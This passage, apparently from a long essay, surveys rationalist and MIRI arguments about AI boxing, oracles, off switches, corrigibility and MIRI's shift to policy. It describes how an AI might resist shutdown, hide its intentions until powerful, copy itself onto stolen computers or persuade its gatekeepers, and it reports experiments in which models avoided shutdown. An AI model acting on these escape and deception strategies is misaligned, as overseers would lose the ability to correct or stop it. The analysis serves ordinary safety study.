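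This reason also covers only the second challenge. The page offers little on the first beyond a speculative remark about undiscovered physics. The isolation failures that Anthropic examined in 2026 all fell under the first challenge.

Further down, the page does say that boxing "may add some degree of safety" while people develop Friendly AI. It lists seven methods, including physical isolation, limits on what goes in and out, regular resets of the AI's memory, and encryption that lets a program run while its contents stay unreadable. Another is a virtual world where the AI would first reveal any bad intentions, which is similar to Cannell's sandbox. The list also includes "motivational control", which isn't really boxing because it works on the AI's goals. The page directs readers to two academic papers, "Thinking inside the box" by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, and "Leakproofing the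 Singularity" by Roman Yampolskiy.

This makes the page fairer to boxing than Muehlhauser's FAQ. It is also fairer about the box games than Yudkowsky's own page, because it reports that the AI player won often but not always. For comparison, the page on the EA Forum (2020), a site for the effective altruism movement, defines boxing in one sentence and refers readers to three pages of a book by Bostrom. It gives no verdict, but it doesn't explain why anyone doubts that boxes work.

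### A deletion that didn't happen

Most of the wiki's text probably dates from 2012, although a shorter version may be older. In his May 2012 post, Muehlhauser proposed a new scholarly wiki, at an estimated cost of $460,000 over two years, and listed "AI Boxing" among the example articles. He wanted readers who already accepted the main premises to be able to skip to the sections on why boxing methods may not work. He added that he did not assume the finished analysis would support the institute's specific positions.

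The LessWrong user Wei Dai suggested improving the existing wiki instead, and the institute did this first. In November, *AI risk-related improvements to the LW wiki* announced many new and expanded articles and thanked eleven contributors, including Armstrong, who co-wrote the first paper on the boxing page's reading list. The project's manager had put content ahead of presentation and hoped LessWrong's users would improve the articles further.

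The page's list of experiments fits this date. It includes a game whose log a player posted in January 2012, but none of the games that LessWrong users reported in 2013.

The revision history of *AI Boxing (Containment)* on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for AI safety research, seems to show that Ruben Bloom of the LessWrong team removed 2,984 characters and added 222 on 16 April 2020. This apparently cut the verdict, the list of methods and the papers, leaving a short definition and the two challenges. On 12 September, Bloom seems to have restored all three by adding 2,996 characters.

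In fact, Bloom had not deleted the old text in April. LessWrong had two pages on boxing at the time. One was an article on the old wiki, which ran on separate software. The other was a new tag, a label that users attach to posts. Bloom's short text was the tag's description. When the team moved the old wiki to the main site that autumn, it found 111 articles that covered the same topics as existing tags. LessWrong's *Pages Imported from the Old Wiki* explains that the team put each article's history before the tag's history and then combined the two texts by hand. In the joined history, the first version of the tag comes right after the last version of the old article, so the change looks like a cut.

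So there is no sign that the editors lost confidence in the verdict and then regained it. But Bloom's description of boxing, written from scratch, didn't include a verdict. The old one returned under a policy of keeping all substantive content from the old wiki, "even if it is a strange fit". The people importing the 573 pages were trying to preserve claims, not check them.

Bloom did make one useful change while combining the texts. The tag's description had defined boxing as isolating an "unaligned" AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with people's. Bloom replaced "unaligned" with "powerful", which is better because people usually want a box when they don't yet know whether an AI's goals are good.

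Oliver Habryka made the last edit, a formatting change, later the same day. The text on LessWrong was unchanged on 4 December 2026. The first challenge it lists is still whether you can "successively" prevent the AI from interacting with the world, presumably a slip for "successfully". In 2012 a commenter on Muehlhauser's proposal warned that most wikis end up abandoned after an initial burst of effort.

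The text therefore doesn't cover language models or the isolated environments in which companies now test them. The list of tagged posts below it is more current, with about ninety entries up to November 2025. They include posts about the 2013 box games, several of which the AI player lost, and a 2022 post titled "I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy". The posts show that people on LessWrong disagree about boxing, which the sentence at the top doesn't suggest.

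### Essays in a sentence or two

The wiki's editors shortened the Sequences much further by summarising each essay, usually in a few sentences. One person who had written "a dozen or two" of these summaries explained in *The Rationalistsphere and the Less Wrong Wiki* that they kept each one under 70 words. They wrote roughly one sentence for each main claim and one for each supporting argument, and left out anecdotes, examples and digressions.

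This method can preserve an argument, but not every summary followed it. On LessWrong's page of summaries for 2008, the entry for an essay on certainty keeps the reasoning that being 99.9999 per cent confident means expecting about one mistake in a million equally likely statements. The entry for another essay contains only the claim that we shouldn't care less about the future than about the present.

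Several essays about words have a short summary and a longer one, and the longer one often includes an example that the short one leaves out. One short summary warns against reasoning as if a definition captured everything that the members of a category share. That warning is hard to apply without the example in the longer summary, in which Plato's followers define a human as a "featherless biped" and Diogenes then shows them a plucked chicken.

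Volunteers also used the summaries in "Rerunning the Sequences", a series in which they reposted the essays in order. *New Less Wrong Feature*, which launched the series, said it was meant to make the essays easier to read or reread, and asked people to write the missing summaries in advance. Each repost contained a summary, a link to the original and a new comment thread. Volunteers made each repost by changing eight items in a template from *Introduction to the Sequence Reruns*.

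MinibearRex reposted "Dreams of Friendliness" on 20 August 2012, according to GreaterWrong, an alternative website for reading LessWrong. The original takes about nine minutes to read, while the summary is 25 words long. It describes building an oracle as "not a trivial problem" and the difficulties as largely those of building a Friendly AI.

This gets the strength of Yudkowsky's conclusion right, since he called an oracle a big problem but not an impossible one. But it only mentions that there are reasons. These are the main steps it leaves out:

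| Step in the essay | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| An AI needs a standard for deciding what to think about and which answer to give. | It answers people who think an oracle needs no goal of any kind. |
| That standard leads the AI to seek information and other resources. | It would make the oracle dangerous, but it is the weakest step, and Legg disputed it. |
| An oracle that ignores the consequences of its answers won't warn its users of dangers, and one that cares about them as people do needs human values. | It connects oracles with Friendly AI. |
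| A rule against side effects works only if someone specifies which effects count. | It answers a common attempt to repair the proposal. |

Someone who has read the essay can use the summary to recall these steps. A newcomer learns only that somebody has considered the idea and found it difficult, about as much as Yudkowsky promised from the weaker entries in his 2001 FAQ. A summary like this is also hard to dispute. Legg could say exactly where he thought the essay went wrong, but a reader who has only the conclusion can't tell which step to question.

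One commenter on the repost questioned the second step by proposing a different design. Once asked a question, this oracle would take in no more information and would assume that its hardware would work as intended, so it would have no reason to upgrade itself or guard against faults. It might still take too long, but a time limit would fix that. The commenter saw one remaining danger: somebody might ask how to get the data for a better answer and be told to build an unsafe oracle. They thought there might be a wide range of designs capable enough to be intelligent but not single-minded enough to be dangerous, though perhaps no easy way to find it without building one. The summary doesn't address this serious reply to the essay.

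The template asked people to comment on the repost instead of the original, so the new thread began without Legg's objections. Another commenter pointed readers back to them, saying that the essay and the discussion with Legg covered most of what people kept repeating, including Karnofsky's recent exchange with the institute. The commenter guessed that Yudkowsky needed "a lot of willpower" not to answer such proposals with a link. But Karnofsky had already read the essay and found that it didn't answer him.

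## Answers to "just turn it off" (2016 to 2026)

People who accept that a box might fail often ask next why someone couldn't just switch the AI off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) opens by quoting a 1951 radio talk in which Alan Turing mentioned the idea. The institute's FAQs of 2001 and 2013 had no question about it, but several later texts include one.

### Four written answers

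The blogger Scott Alexander (Alexander, 2016) loosely adapted his *Superintelligence FAQ* from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He imagined an AI whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, and which starts taking over the world to get more computers. He argued that people couldn't then turn it off, because such an AI "will work hard to prevent scenarios where it calculates zero digits of pi". He conceded that it couldn't do much to resist while it was safely contained, but he had already argued that containment is hard. His next answer covers an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough not to need to.

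AISafety.info is a question-and-answer site run by specialists and volunteers. Its entry *Why can't we just turn the AI off* warns that an AI might want to avoid a shutdown and that "if it is capable enough, it would succeed". It compares the AI to a parent who places no value on their own life but would still resist a killer, because a dead parent can't protect a child. The comparison is good because it doesn't depend on a survival instinct, which Yudkowsky told people in 2001 not to expect in an AI. The entry mentions hiding and copying only in a footnote.

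*The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 introduction, states the main point: "shutting down the AI counts as an obstacle to the AI's objective". MIRI adds that a superintelligence would conceal its intentions, and that economies will come to depend on AI, making a shutdown costly.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, answered the question again on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their page, *Can we just pull the plug?*, opens with "It's hard to just unplug a datacenter." They first discuss the companies that own the AI, then what the AI might do.

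| Text | The AI has reason to resist | It hides its intentions | It has copies elsewhere | Its owners don't want to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence FAQ* | Main answer | Next answer | In an earlier answer, on hacking | Absent |
| AISafety.info | Main answer | Footnote | Footnote | Absent |
| *The Problem* | Argued at length | Argued | Mentioned only in passing | Argued from economic dependence |
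| *Can we just pull the plug?* | Assumed | Argued | Argued | Opening reason |

An AI will hide or copy itself to avoid a shutdown only if it has some reason to avoid one. So if the argument about its goals fails, the arguments about hiding and copying become much weaker, but the argument about owners doesn't, because it doesn't depend on the AI's motives.

### Why an AI might resist

Suppose an AI's only goal is to calculate digits of pi, and it would produce 100 trillion of them this year if left running. There is a 10 per cent chance that its operators will switch it off before it starts. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected output is 90 trillion digits. If it can disable the switch using computing time that would have produced 1 trillion digits, its expected output is 99 trillion, so it disables the switch.

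Now suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the operators will catch the AI in the attempt and unplug it. Its expected total from disabling the switch falls to about 79 trillion, and it does better to leave the switch alone. So the argument needs an AI that has a suitable goal and is capable enough to expect success. The Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* adds that an AI might succeed by talking its overseers out of a shutdown, which is the argument from the box games.

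The goal also has to benefit from more running time. Alexander distinguished open-ended goals, such as finding as many digits as possible, from closed-ended ones, such as finding the first hundred. Once an AI has found its hundred digits, it gains much less by staying on. *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein 2024) describes an extreme case, an AI whose final goal is to be shut down. Its makers would put barriers in the way of shutdown until it had done some useful work. If the AI gained control of its off switch, it would press it. MIRI's claim that an AI will treat shutdown as an obstacle if it is "highly capable and goal-oriented at all" is therefore too strong, although most goals that people would pay for do benefit from more running time.

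Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, raises a more general objection. An AI may have many goals, and some of them, such as respect for people's wishes, can count against staying on. Self-preservation might help with one goal and hurt the rest, so we can't predict what the AI will do without knowing all its goals and how much each one matters. Thorstad adds that an argument about existential risk must show that the AI would resist shutdown when carrying on would cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe would badly set back many goals, and an AI with such goals would have a reason to stop.

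This is a fair criticism of the short answers, which move from "almost any goal" to resistance in a few sentences. But Thorstad's alternative works only if the AI cares enough about people's wishes, and MIRI argues separately that current training methods can't reliably produce an AI that does. The off-switch argument depends on that claim, so someone who thinks developers will get an AI's goals roughly right has little reason to accept the argument.

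In experiments in 2025 and 2026, some leading models avoided a shutdown that would have interrupted their task, sometimes after researchers had told them to allow it. Clearer instructions greatly reduced this behaviour and sometimes eliminated it, so the main dispute is whether it shows a tendency to resist being stopped or mostly confusion about which instruction should come first.

### Why a button is hard to design

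In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, another page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares explain what goes wrong with the obvious versions of a programmer's natural response, which is to give the AI two goals and a button that switches between them. They say of the claim that an AI will protect its goals, "We've been giving this reply for well over a decade now."

Suppose the AI's goal is to follow instructions until someone presses the button, then shut down cleanly. If it expects to score 60 points for following instructions and 50 for a clean shutdown, it will try to keep people away from the button. If a shutdown scores 70, it will have an incentive to get the button pressed, which it could do by frightening people. The designers might set both scores at 60 so that the AI has no preference, but if a setback then lowers the score it expects from following instructions to 40, it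 will again have an incentive to get the button pressed.

MIRI held workshops on this puzzle, but none of the mathematicians who came found a really good solution. Thornley (2024) later proved in *The shutdown problem* that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the button press, even when they must give up something else they value. One condition is that the agent cares about the results of tampering with the button but not about the tampering itself. Thorstad thinks an AI that respected people's wishes would break this condition once someone had asked it to stop. He compares it to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

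An AI that accepts correction is called corrigible, and AISafety.info says it isn't clear how to build a goal-directed one "even in simple cases". That is now out of date for at least one simple case, because Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* formally solves a version of the off-switch game described below. The agent has five separate sets of values in strict order of priority, including deference to people and keeping the switch usable, and its ordinary task has only a limited reward. This shows that such an agent is possible on paper, but developers would still have to get these values into a large trained model and check that they were there.

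AISafety.info concedes in a footnote that a calculator is perfectly corrigible and that some modern language models arguably are too. The difficulty it describes is with powerful AIs that pursue goals, but someone who asks the question today may well be thinking of a chatbot.

### An AI that is unsure of its goals

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed instead to build an AI that tries to do what a person wants but isn't certain what that is. In their off-switch game, a robot considers an action that may be good or bad for its owner. It can act at once and bypass the switch, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, giving the owner a chance to switch it off.

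Suppose the robot estimates a 60 per cent chance that the action is worth 10 points to the owner and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for the owner to decide, a sensible owner will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points on average. The robot therefore gains 4 points by leaving the switch alone, because it can use the owner's decision as information about what the owner wants.

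This result holds only if the robot is unsure and the owner chooses well. With the numbers above, the robot will still wait unless the owner makes the wrong choice more than 40 per cent of the time. But if the robot is 99 per cent sure that the action is good, it will bypass an owner who is wrong more than 1 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that bypassing the owner is sometimes right. For example, they say a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

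MIRI's answer, Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, describes an option that the off-switch game leaves out. The AI could avoid being shut down, study people until it has learned all it can about what they want, and then act on its own conclusions. At that point it would have no reason to defer to anyone. An AI that could foresee this would have a reason to resist shutdown from the start.

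Alexander found this argument hard to follow and explained it with an example in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). An AI thinks that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, but its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch, so the AI concludes that blue paperclips are wrong. If it now makes equal amounts of the other two products, it will achieve half of the possible value. If people left to themselves would achieve 60 per cent, as the AI measures it, shutting down is better than splitting production. But the AI could achieve nearly all of the value by refusing to shut down, finding out which of the two products people want and making only that.

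The AI in this example wrongly concludes that people want a world full of office supplies because the rule it uses to work out what they want is wrong, and more information won't correct the rule. If the rule were right, an AI that had learned everything would do what people wanted, and its refusal to shut down would matter much less. So the answer refutes the idea that uncertainty alone makes an AI safe to correct, because people most need the switch when they have made a mistake in the rule.

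Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, replied to Alexander that giving an AI a way to learn human values is real progress. He compared it to writing down a method for finding square roots instead of guessing the square root of an enormous number. Yudkowsky agreed that it was progress towards an AI with good goals, but not towards one that people could switch off. He said it is "never the best course of action" for an AI to let itself be shut down. "Never" is too strong, because an AI that is still learning might do serious harm by its own standards, and would then have a reason to stop.

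### Hiding until it is too late

Alexander asked readers to imagine a human-level AI that expects to become superintelligent and wants to calculate as many digits of pi as it can. If it tries to seize more computers now, it will probably fail, and its operators will reprogram it. If it calculates quietly and reassures them, they may let it become powerful enough to succeed. MIRI describes this strategy as "Lay low and act nice until you have an opportunity to seize power" and says that even fairly unintelligent people can manage it.

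An AI needs more than intelligence to hide a plan and wait to carry it out. It must want something that it can still get much later, and it must expect its present goals to survive until then, which it can't count on if its developers often retrain it. It must also hide the plan from people who can read its reasoning and inspect its internal workings. These conditions might all hold, but they are separate claims from the claim that an AI would resist being shut down.

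If the argument is right, good behaviour is also hard to interpret. Alexander wrote that if an AI told to cure cancer becomes a diligent researcher, it may have understood what people meant, it may be sincere now but turn dangerous once it has more power, or it may be pretending. Watching it work won't show which is true, so the argument gives us good reason to study what goes on inside an AI, but not to conclude that any particular AI is deceiving us.

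Operators could also be too late to switch off an AI that hasn't deceived them. The EA Forum post *Can't we just unplug it?* notes that if a system becomes powerful fast enough, people won't have time to react even if they have access to the switch.

### Copies elsewhere

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that by the time operators notice an escape, the AI could be running in a rogue state's data centre or as smaller copies on stolen computers. Switching off the original would then achieve little.

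For this to happen, the AI has to access the large files that make it up, move them past the company's security and find enough suitable computers to run them on. The owners of those computers must also fail to notice, or refuse to help switch it off. The largest models need a lot of specialised hardware, which is presumably why Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the AI would learn to make smaller copies. Each step is a failure of containment, so the argument assumes that containment fails and can't be used to show that it does. Better security also makes an off switch more useful. Open-weight models are an exception, because copies are already widespread.

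A company that wants to stop its own AI may have to do more than press one button. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* imagines an engineer at OpenAI discovering that GPT-4 is secretly preparing to copy itself across the internet. OpenAI would have to turn off ChatGPT and several services for other businesses, in more than one data centre, though it could prepare for this in advance.

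### Owners who don't want to stop

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies have already seen AIs plan to steal their own files and have found a reason to dismiss each incident, such as that the AI was incompetent or the test was artificial. This is slightly at odds with the argument that a dangerous AI would hide its plans, since its owners would then have no warning to ignore. But weaker AIs could give warnings that their owners dismiss, and stronger ones could later give none.

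Roko (2023), in *Why can't you just turn it off?*, used the example of OpenAI's board, which dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and soon had to back down after he rallied the staff. Roko concluded that "the AI won". But the board wasn't trying to switch off a dangerous model, and OpenAI's models kept running throughout, so the episode is weak evidence of what would happen in an emergency. It does show that people with formal authority to stop a company may lack the power to do it.

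Wider dependence on AI would make stopping even harder. Aguirre, in *Couldn't we just turn AGI off*, suggests that turning off our AI systems may one day be no more possible than turning off social media or the internet. *Can't we just unplug it?* asks who "we" are and how "we" would agree to turn AI off.

This argument is the easiest to believe, because it only requires that stopping be expensive and the evidence of danger be open to doubt. Second Thoughts compares the owners to a launch team that kept convincing itself a storm would miss its rocket, because moving the rocket indoors would have delayed the launch. When the team finally accepted that a hurricane was coming, it was too late to move the rocket. But owners don't always refuse to stop. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter users, though it could easily go back to the previous version. The argument also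 assumes that nobody can force owners to stop, and governments could change that.

### MIRI turns to governments

In 2001, Yudkowsky expected compulsory rules on AI to be unworkable, and MIRI put its hopes in a careful team building Friendly AI first. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI (2024) announced that it would prioritise policy and public communication over research. It now wanted an international agreement to stop progress towards AI smarter than people until researchers understand it far better. A few months later, Duleba (2024) wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that the aim was to "convince major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide".

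MIRI said it made the change partly because it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. Its leaders had concluded in 2020 that their latest research programme had "largely failed", and GPT-4 was then more impressive than some of them had expected. The other reason was that the public and politicians were more willing to listen than MIRI had thought. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *TIME*, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, was the magazine's most-read page for a week. The heads of several leading AI companies signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

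MIRI still thought that a treaty would be extremely difficult and that policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but it considered every other plan it knew of even less likely to succeed. So its position had changed because it had become much more pessimistic about the alternative, not because it had decided that Yudkowsky was wrong in 2001 about how hard regulation would be.

Some people close to MIRI disagreed. Lisa Thiergart, who worked there, thought research was still its greater strength and wanted more of that research to go into safety standards for regulators. A commenter on the update argued that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to the technical problem, many with similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem couldn't be solved in time. This is a reasonable objection to MIRI's pessimism about research, but it doesn't show that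 research would be fast enough without a halt.

*The Problem* goes further than the 2024 update in rejecting the old plan. MIRI writes that having the right people build superintelligence before the wrong people do would not solve the problem, because superintelligence built with present methods would destroy whoever built it. The institute's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not respond aggressively.

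### Two meanings of "off switch"

MIRI now says that people probably couldn't switch off a misaligned superintelligence, and that the world's most urgent task is to build an "off switch" for AI development. Its 2025 research agenda on AI governance defines an Off Switch as the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development on demand. A Halt is a worldwide moratorium that would use those means and might have to last for decades. According to *The Problem*, building the switch would involve tracking the relevant hardware, confining advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites and agreeing in advance who gives the order to stop. Some of these measures resemble the inspectors and chip controls that Bill Hibbard proposed in 2003, but MIRI's plan leaves out his compulsory goal for AIs, which Yudkowsky objected to.

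MIRI's chief executive told a Canadian parliamentary committee, "Building an off-switch doesn't mean it would shut down all AI development" (openparliament.ca). It would let governments impose strict limits if they later found the political will. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* also presents the switch as a way to keep that option open.

The distinction is consistent with MIRI's earlier arguments. An AI can't resist, hide or copy itself before it is built, so inspectors would only have to outwit people. But a company or government could fight the restrictions, conceal a project or move it to another country. The argument about reluctant owners also applies in full to this switch, since companies and governments would have to give up money and military advantage while the danger was still in dispute. MIRI's agenda lists "Difficult to implement" and "Not a complete strategy"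 among the drawbacks.

The two meanings overlap in one place. MIRI says governments could also use the switch in lesser emergencies, for example to stop AI systems that are spreading misinformation during an epidemic or slowing down the internet by getting stuck in loops with one another. MIRI evidently expects people to be able to turn off these finished, already running systems, so its argument against switching off an AI applies only to superintelligence.

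The blogger Bayesian Investor, in *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025), strongly agreed that creating an off switch should come first but had some doubts about a long halt. MIRI had hoped for this kind of partial support. It also warns that waiting to see is probably not survivable, because nobody can predict when superintelligence will arrive. If so, governments would have to use the switch before they had clear evidence that they needed it.

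## What the texts share, where they differ and how they shaped discussion

Proposals for a box, an oracle, a set of rules or an off switch all got much the same reply, which was that a restraint works only against the moves its designers foresee, and a much more capable AI will find others. Most of the texts also give reasons of their own. The table below leaves out the 2010 sandbox thread, where readers improvised their answers.

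| Year | Text and form | Proposal answered | Main reason | Evidence offered | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | "Creating Friendly AI", a design with a FAQ | Rules and inhibitions inside the AI | An AI will drop rules that it has no reason of its own to keep | Argument from evolution and software | Firm on rules, but admits that nothing is perfectly safe |
| 2002 | Yudkowsky's AI-Box page, a dialogue and a game | A box with one gatekeeper | The AI would persuade the gatekeeper | Two secret games | "Would" in one line, "can probably" in another |
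| 2008 | "That Alien Message", a story | Keeping the AI ignorant | A fast mind can learn a lot from little data | Fiction and a mathematical limit | Firm |
| 2008 | "Dreams of Friendliness", an essay | An oracle | The AI needs a standard for choosing answers, and it may be the wrong one | Thought experiments | A big problem, but not an impossible one |
| 2011–2013 | MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* | A box, added rules | Temptation, persuasion and other builders | Box games, without results | "Reasons to suspect" for boxes, "nearly certain to fail" for rules |
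| 2012 | Reply on tool AI, an essay | A tool | People can't check a plan that took original research | Examples from existing software | Accepts that a tool might be the best design |
| About 2012 | LessWrong's wiki page on boxing | A box | Persuasion | Box games, including losses | "Not regarded as likely" to work in the long term |
| 2016 | *Superintelligence FAQ* | A box, rules, an off switch | A box that is safe is useless, and an AI will resist shutdown | Analogies | "Possibly safe" for a box, a flat "No" for the switch |
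| 2025 | MIRI's "The Problem" and the book's website | An off switch | The AI will resist and its owners will hesitate | Argument and companies' past behaviour | Firm about superintelligence |

The strength of the wording doesn't match the strength of the evidence. Muehlhauser used the firmest phrase in the table, "nearly certain to fail", for added rules, where he had an argument but no test. He wrote only of reasons to suspect that boxes would fail, although he could cite the games as evidence. Yudkowsky's reply on tool AI, written for a well-informed critic, concedes the most.

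The reasons also changed over time. Until about 2012, the usual worry was that the AI would persuade its gatekeeper. Alexander's FAQ gives more weight to what people would want from a boxed AI, and the 2025 answers give more to companies that don't want to stop. These later reasons need fewer assumptions about how a superintelligence would think, but they weren't new. Yudkowsky had warned of less scrupulous rivals in 1998.

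### Talking its way out, from 1998 to 2025

Nearly all the texts on boxing claim that a superintelligence could talk its way out. In 1998 Yudkowsky wrote only that it might manipulate the people it deals with. The 2002 page states the claim with varying confidence. Person2 first says that a transhuman AI "would just convince you to let it out". A few lines later, the claim is that an AI that thinks both faster and better than a human "can probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". In the rules, Yudkowsky called this a "very strong claim under dispute". People can quote any of these three versions, and the first is the easiest to remember.

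Yudkowsky described the games again in a 2008 essay, *Shut up and do the impossible*. He recalled that the second gatekeeper had said before playing that the first gatekeeper's defeat "doesn't constitute a proof". That was correct, and a second defeat would not have been a proof either.

"That Alien Message", from the same year, does not qualify its outcome with a "probably". The humans talk the aliens into giving them internet access because the author wrote it that way, and a story has no natural place to state how likely that outcome was.

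Muehlhauser's FAQ made the claim even stronger. It still begins with "reasons to suspect", but then says a superintelligence "will generate far more persuasive techniques" than people can imagine. Yudkowsky had called the games' results "strictly anecdotal evidence", but MIRI's FAQ gives the games more weight by calling them "preliminary experiments", which suggests that a fuller series was planned.

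The wiki's page, which also appears on the Alignment Forum, makes the milder claim that a superintelligence "could persuade someone", and it reports that the AI players didn't win every game. In 2014 Muehlhauser and Bostrom left out the games and advised only against being confident that a box would work.

In his 2016 FAQ, Alexander first presented a superintelligence's power to manipulate people as a possibility, then later treated it as a fact. In an early answer, he wrote that a superintelligence "might be able to" analyse people deeply enough to understand the hopes and fears of everyone it negotiates with. He added that it might even find a pattern of sounds that hypnotises listeners, an idea he called "kind of silly". Much later, in an answer about telling an AI to do what we want, he asked readers to remember that it "has extraordinary powers of social manipulation", though nothing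 in between had shown this. He was probably relying on his memory of the earlier answer.

His answer about boxes doesn't need that premise. He granted that a superintelligence might be secure in an airtight chamber deep in a cave, with no internet connection and only trained security experts to talk to. But he called such an AI "possibly safe but definitely useless", because people built it to do things like cure cancer. If it gives them a cure and they inject the chemical into millions of people, the AI has affected the outside world without persuading anyone to release it. If they never ask for one, other teams will still build their own AIs, and a later team may be less careful.

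This argument is better than the one about gatekeepers, although "definitely useless" overstates it. A computer can check a mathematical proof whatever its source, so a boxed AI that produced only proofs would be useful and fairly safe. A drug is harder to check, because a trial might miss harm that the AI had deliberately delayed.

*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, similarly argues that asking a boxed AI to invent a new technology already gives it a rich channel of influence, and that checking the invention would be like trying to understand a machine built by hostile aliens. The page then calls the idea of boxing "rather quaint", since companies now work hard to connect their AIs to the internet. That describes the companies fairly, but it doesn't show that a box would fail.

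Another short answer, *Why can't we just "put the AI in a box"*, grants that a secure environment makes an AI safer and warns that it "might not be safe enough". That conclusion is about as careful as any version of it, but the evidence is still one-sided. The answer mentions that people have talked their way out of the box and leaves out those who failed.

### What the links saved

In 2013 Yudkowsky bluntly defended dismissing proposals quickly. He had seen many people come up with safety ideas that they thought might have a 40 per cent chance of working, and he was sure the real chance was zero. If he was right, writing a fresh reply to each one would have taken time from the few people who could do better work.

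A cryptography research assistant agreed with him, writing that people who have never tried to build a secure system find it very hard to see how difficult it is. Cryptographers have a similar problem with amateurs who invent their own ciphers, and also send them to standard texts.

A fixed text also gives everyone the same thing to argue about. Legg, Karnofsky and titotal could each point to the step they rejected, which is hard to do when an opinion is scattered across many forum threads. An author can also correct a text, as Muehlhauser did with his FAQ, and a newcomer could catch up in an evening without asking anyone. But these benefits depend on the text answering the reader's question, and Karnofsky found that the texts people sent him mostly didn't answer his.

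### Fox and Sotala's objection

Joshua Fox and Sotala, in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (2013), argued that the institute was neglecting imperfect safety measures. As they understood the plan, the institute would first develop a perfect theory of Friendly AI and then build the AI before anyone else. They thought a team willing to use rough methods would build AI sooner, so somebody should work on safety for the messy systems such teams would build. Their examples of this work included a set of boxing tools for use before any intelligence explosion.

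To illustrate this, they compared a perfect theory that offers complete safety but has a 10 per cent chance of success with a rougher approach that offers 40 per cent safety and has a 40 per cent chance of success. Multiplying the two figures gives 10 per cent for the first and 16 per cent for the second. They admitted that this comparison could be wrong if rough designs were 99 per cent certain to explode at once, but thought that an intuitive "99%" should usually be read as about 70 per cent. They also argued that even a proven design would need ordinary safeguards, because the proof or the program might contain an error.

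Yudkowsky replied that the 40 per cent was imaginary. An AI that rewrites itself might make a billion changes, and if each carries a small independent risk of corrupting its goals, the risks add up. With a risk of one in 100 million per change, for example, its goals would survive a billion changes about once in 22,000 tries. He argued that someone content with a rough estimate would never look closely enough to discover this, and would put the chance of disaster at 60 per cent when it was really close to 100.

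The calculation is right, and it is a good reason to distrust round numbers. But it applies to an AI that rewrites itself a billion times without supervision, whereas Fox and Sotala had proposed boxing tools for the stage before that. It also doesn't answer their point about faulty proofs. The cryptographer who defended Yudkowsky had seen a theorem from a major peer-reviewed journal fail when a student tried to implement it.

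Another commenter asked what the backup plan was if a proof turned out to be wrong. The answer was many layers of security, with boxing as one of them. For example, certain actions by the AI could trigger an alarm that something had gone wrong with its goals. Yudkowsky answered, "That's not 'boxing'." To him, boxing meant a human matching wits with a possibly hostile transhuman AI over a text channel, "and it is stupid". The other commenter had never understood the word so narrowly, and this difference was a large part of the disagreement. Yudkowsky had come to define the proposal by the rules of the 2002 game, so an argument against the game seemed to rule out every kind of box.

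After renaming the idea, Yudkowsky accepted some of it. He thought alarms and human monitors could serve as fallbacks, since they might reveal an unsafe approach early enough for people to abandon it. He objected to developers who would fix the fault that set off the alarm and carry on. This advice is useful to anyone who builds a box, but none of the short answers on boxing includes it.

The thread then turned to whether layers help. An AI with an even chance of beating each of two independent layers will beat both one time in four, but if a single flaw lets it through both, the second layer adds nothing. One commenter called it a virtual certainty that a transhuman AI would find such a flaw, and the defender of layers complained of "ascribing magical powers" to the AI. A third commenter thought both had missed Yudkowsky's point that no set of layers would make an AI with badly designed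 goals safe enough to justify building it. This is the best reading of his position, but it is advice for someone who can choose not to build the AI, and Fox and Sotala were worried about people who would build it anyway.

### What the practice cost

The argument over the word "boxing" is one example of a wider habit. Regulars sorted a proposal by type and then responded to the type instead of the specific proposal, as some did with Cannell's sandbox. Yudkowsky's 2001 script encouraged this. Sorting is a reasonable first step, but it becomes a problem when the person proposing an unusual version is a newcomer, who has the least standing to insist that it is different.

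The second drawback was that people applied answers about superintelligence to weaker systems. *How to Study Unsafe AGI’s safely*, a LessWrong post, criticized discussion on the site for focusing very strongly on AIs that can modify themselves or build others in an intelligence explosion. The post described a hypothetical future project whose managers choose traditional computer security because provably safe methods can't be ready in time. Those managers would need to know how to study a dangerous but limited AI, which a text on why boxes fail against a superintelligence wouldn't explain.

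In 2023 a newcomer to LessWrong asked, "Why have we given up?" The newcomer accepted that a superintelligence would almost certainly escape eventually but thought that people could still hinder it. As an example, the newcomer said that the chess program Stockfish would beat them a hundred times in a row when it played without its queen, but usually lost when it also played without its rooks. The newcomer also suggested that a box that eventually fails might at least warn people of the danger.

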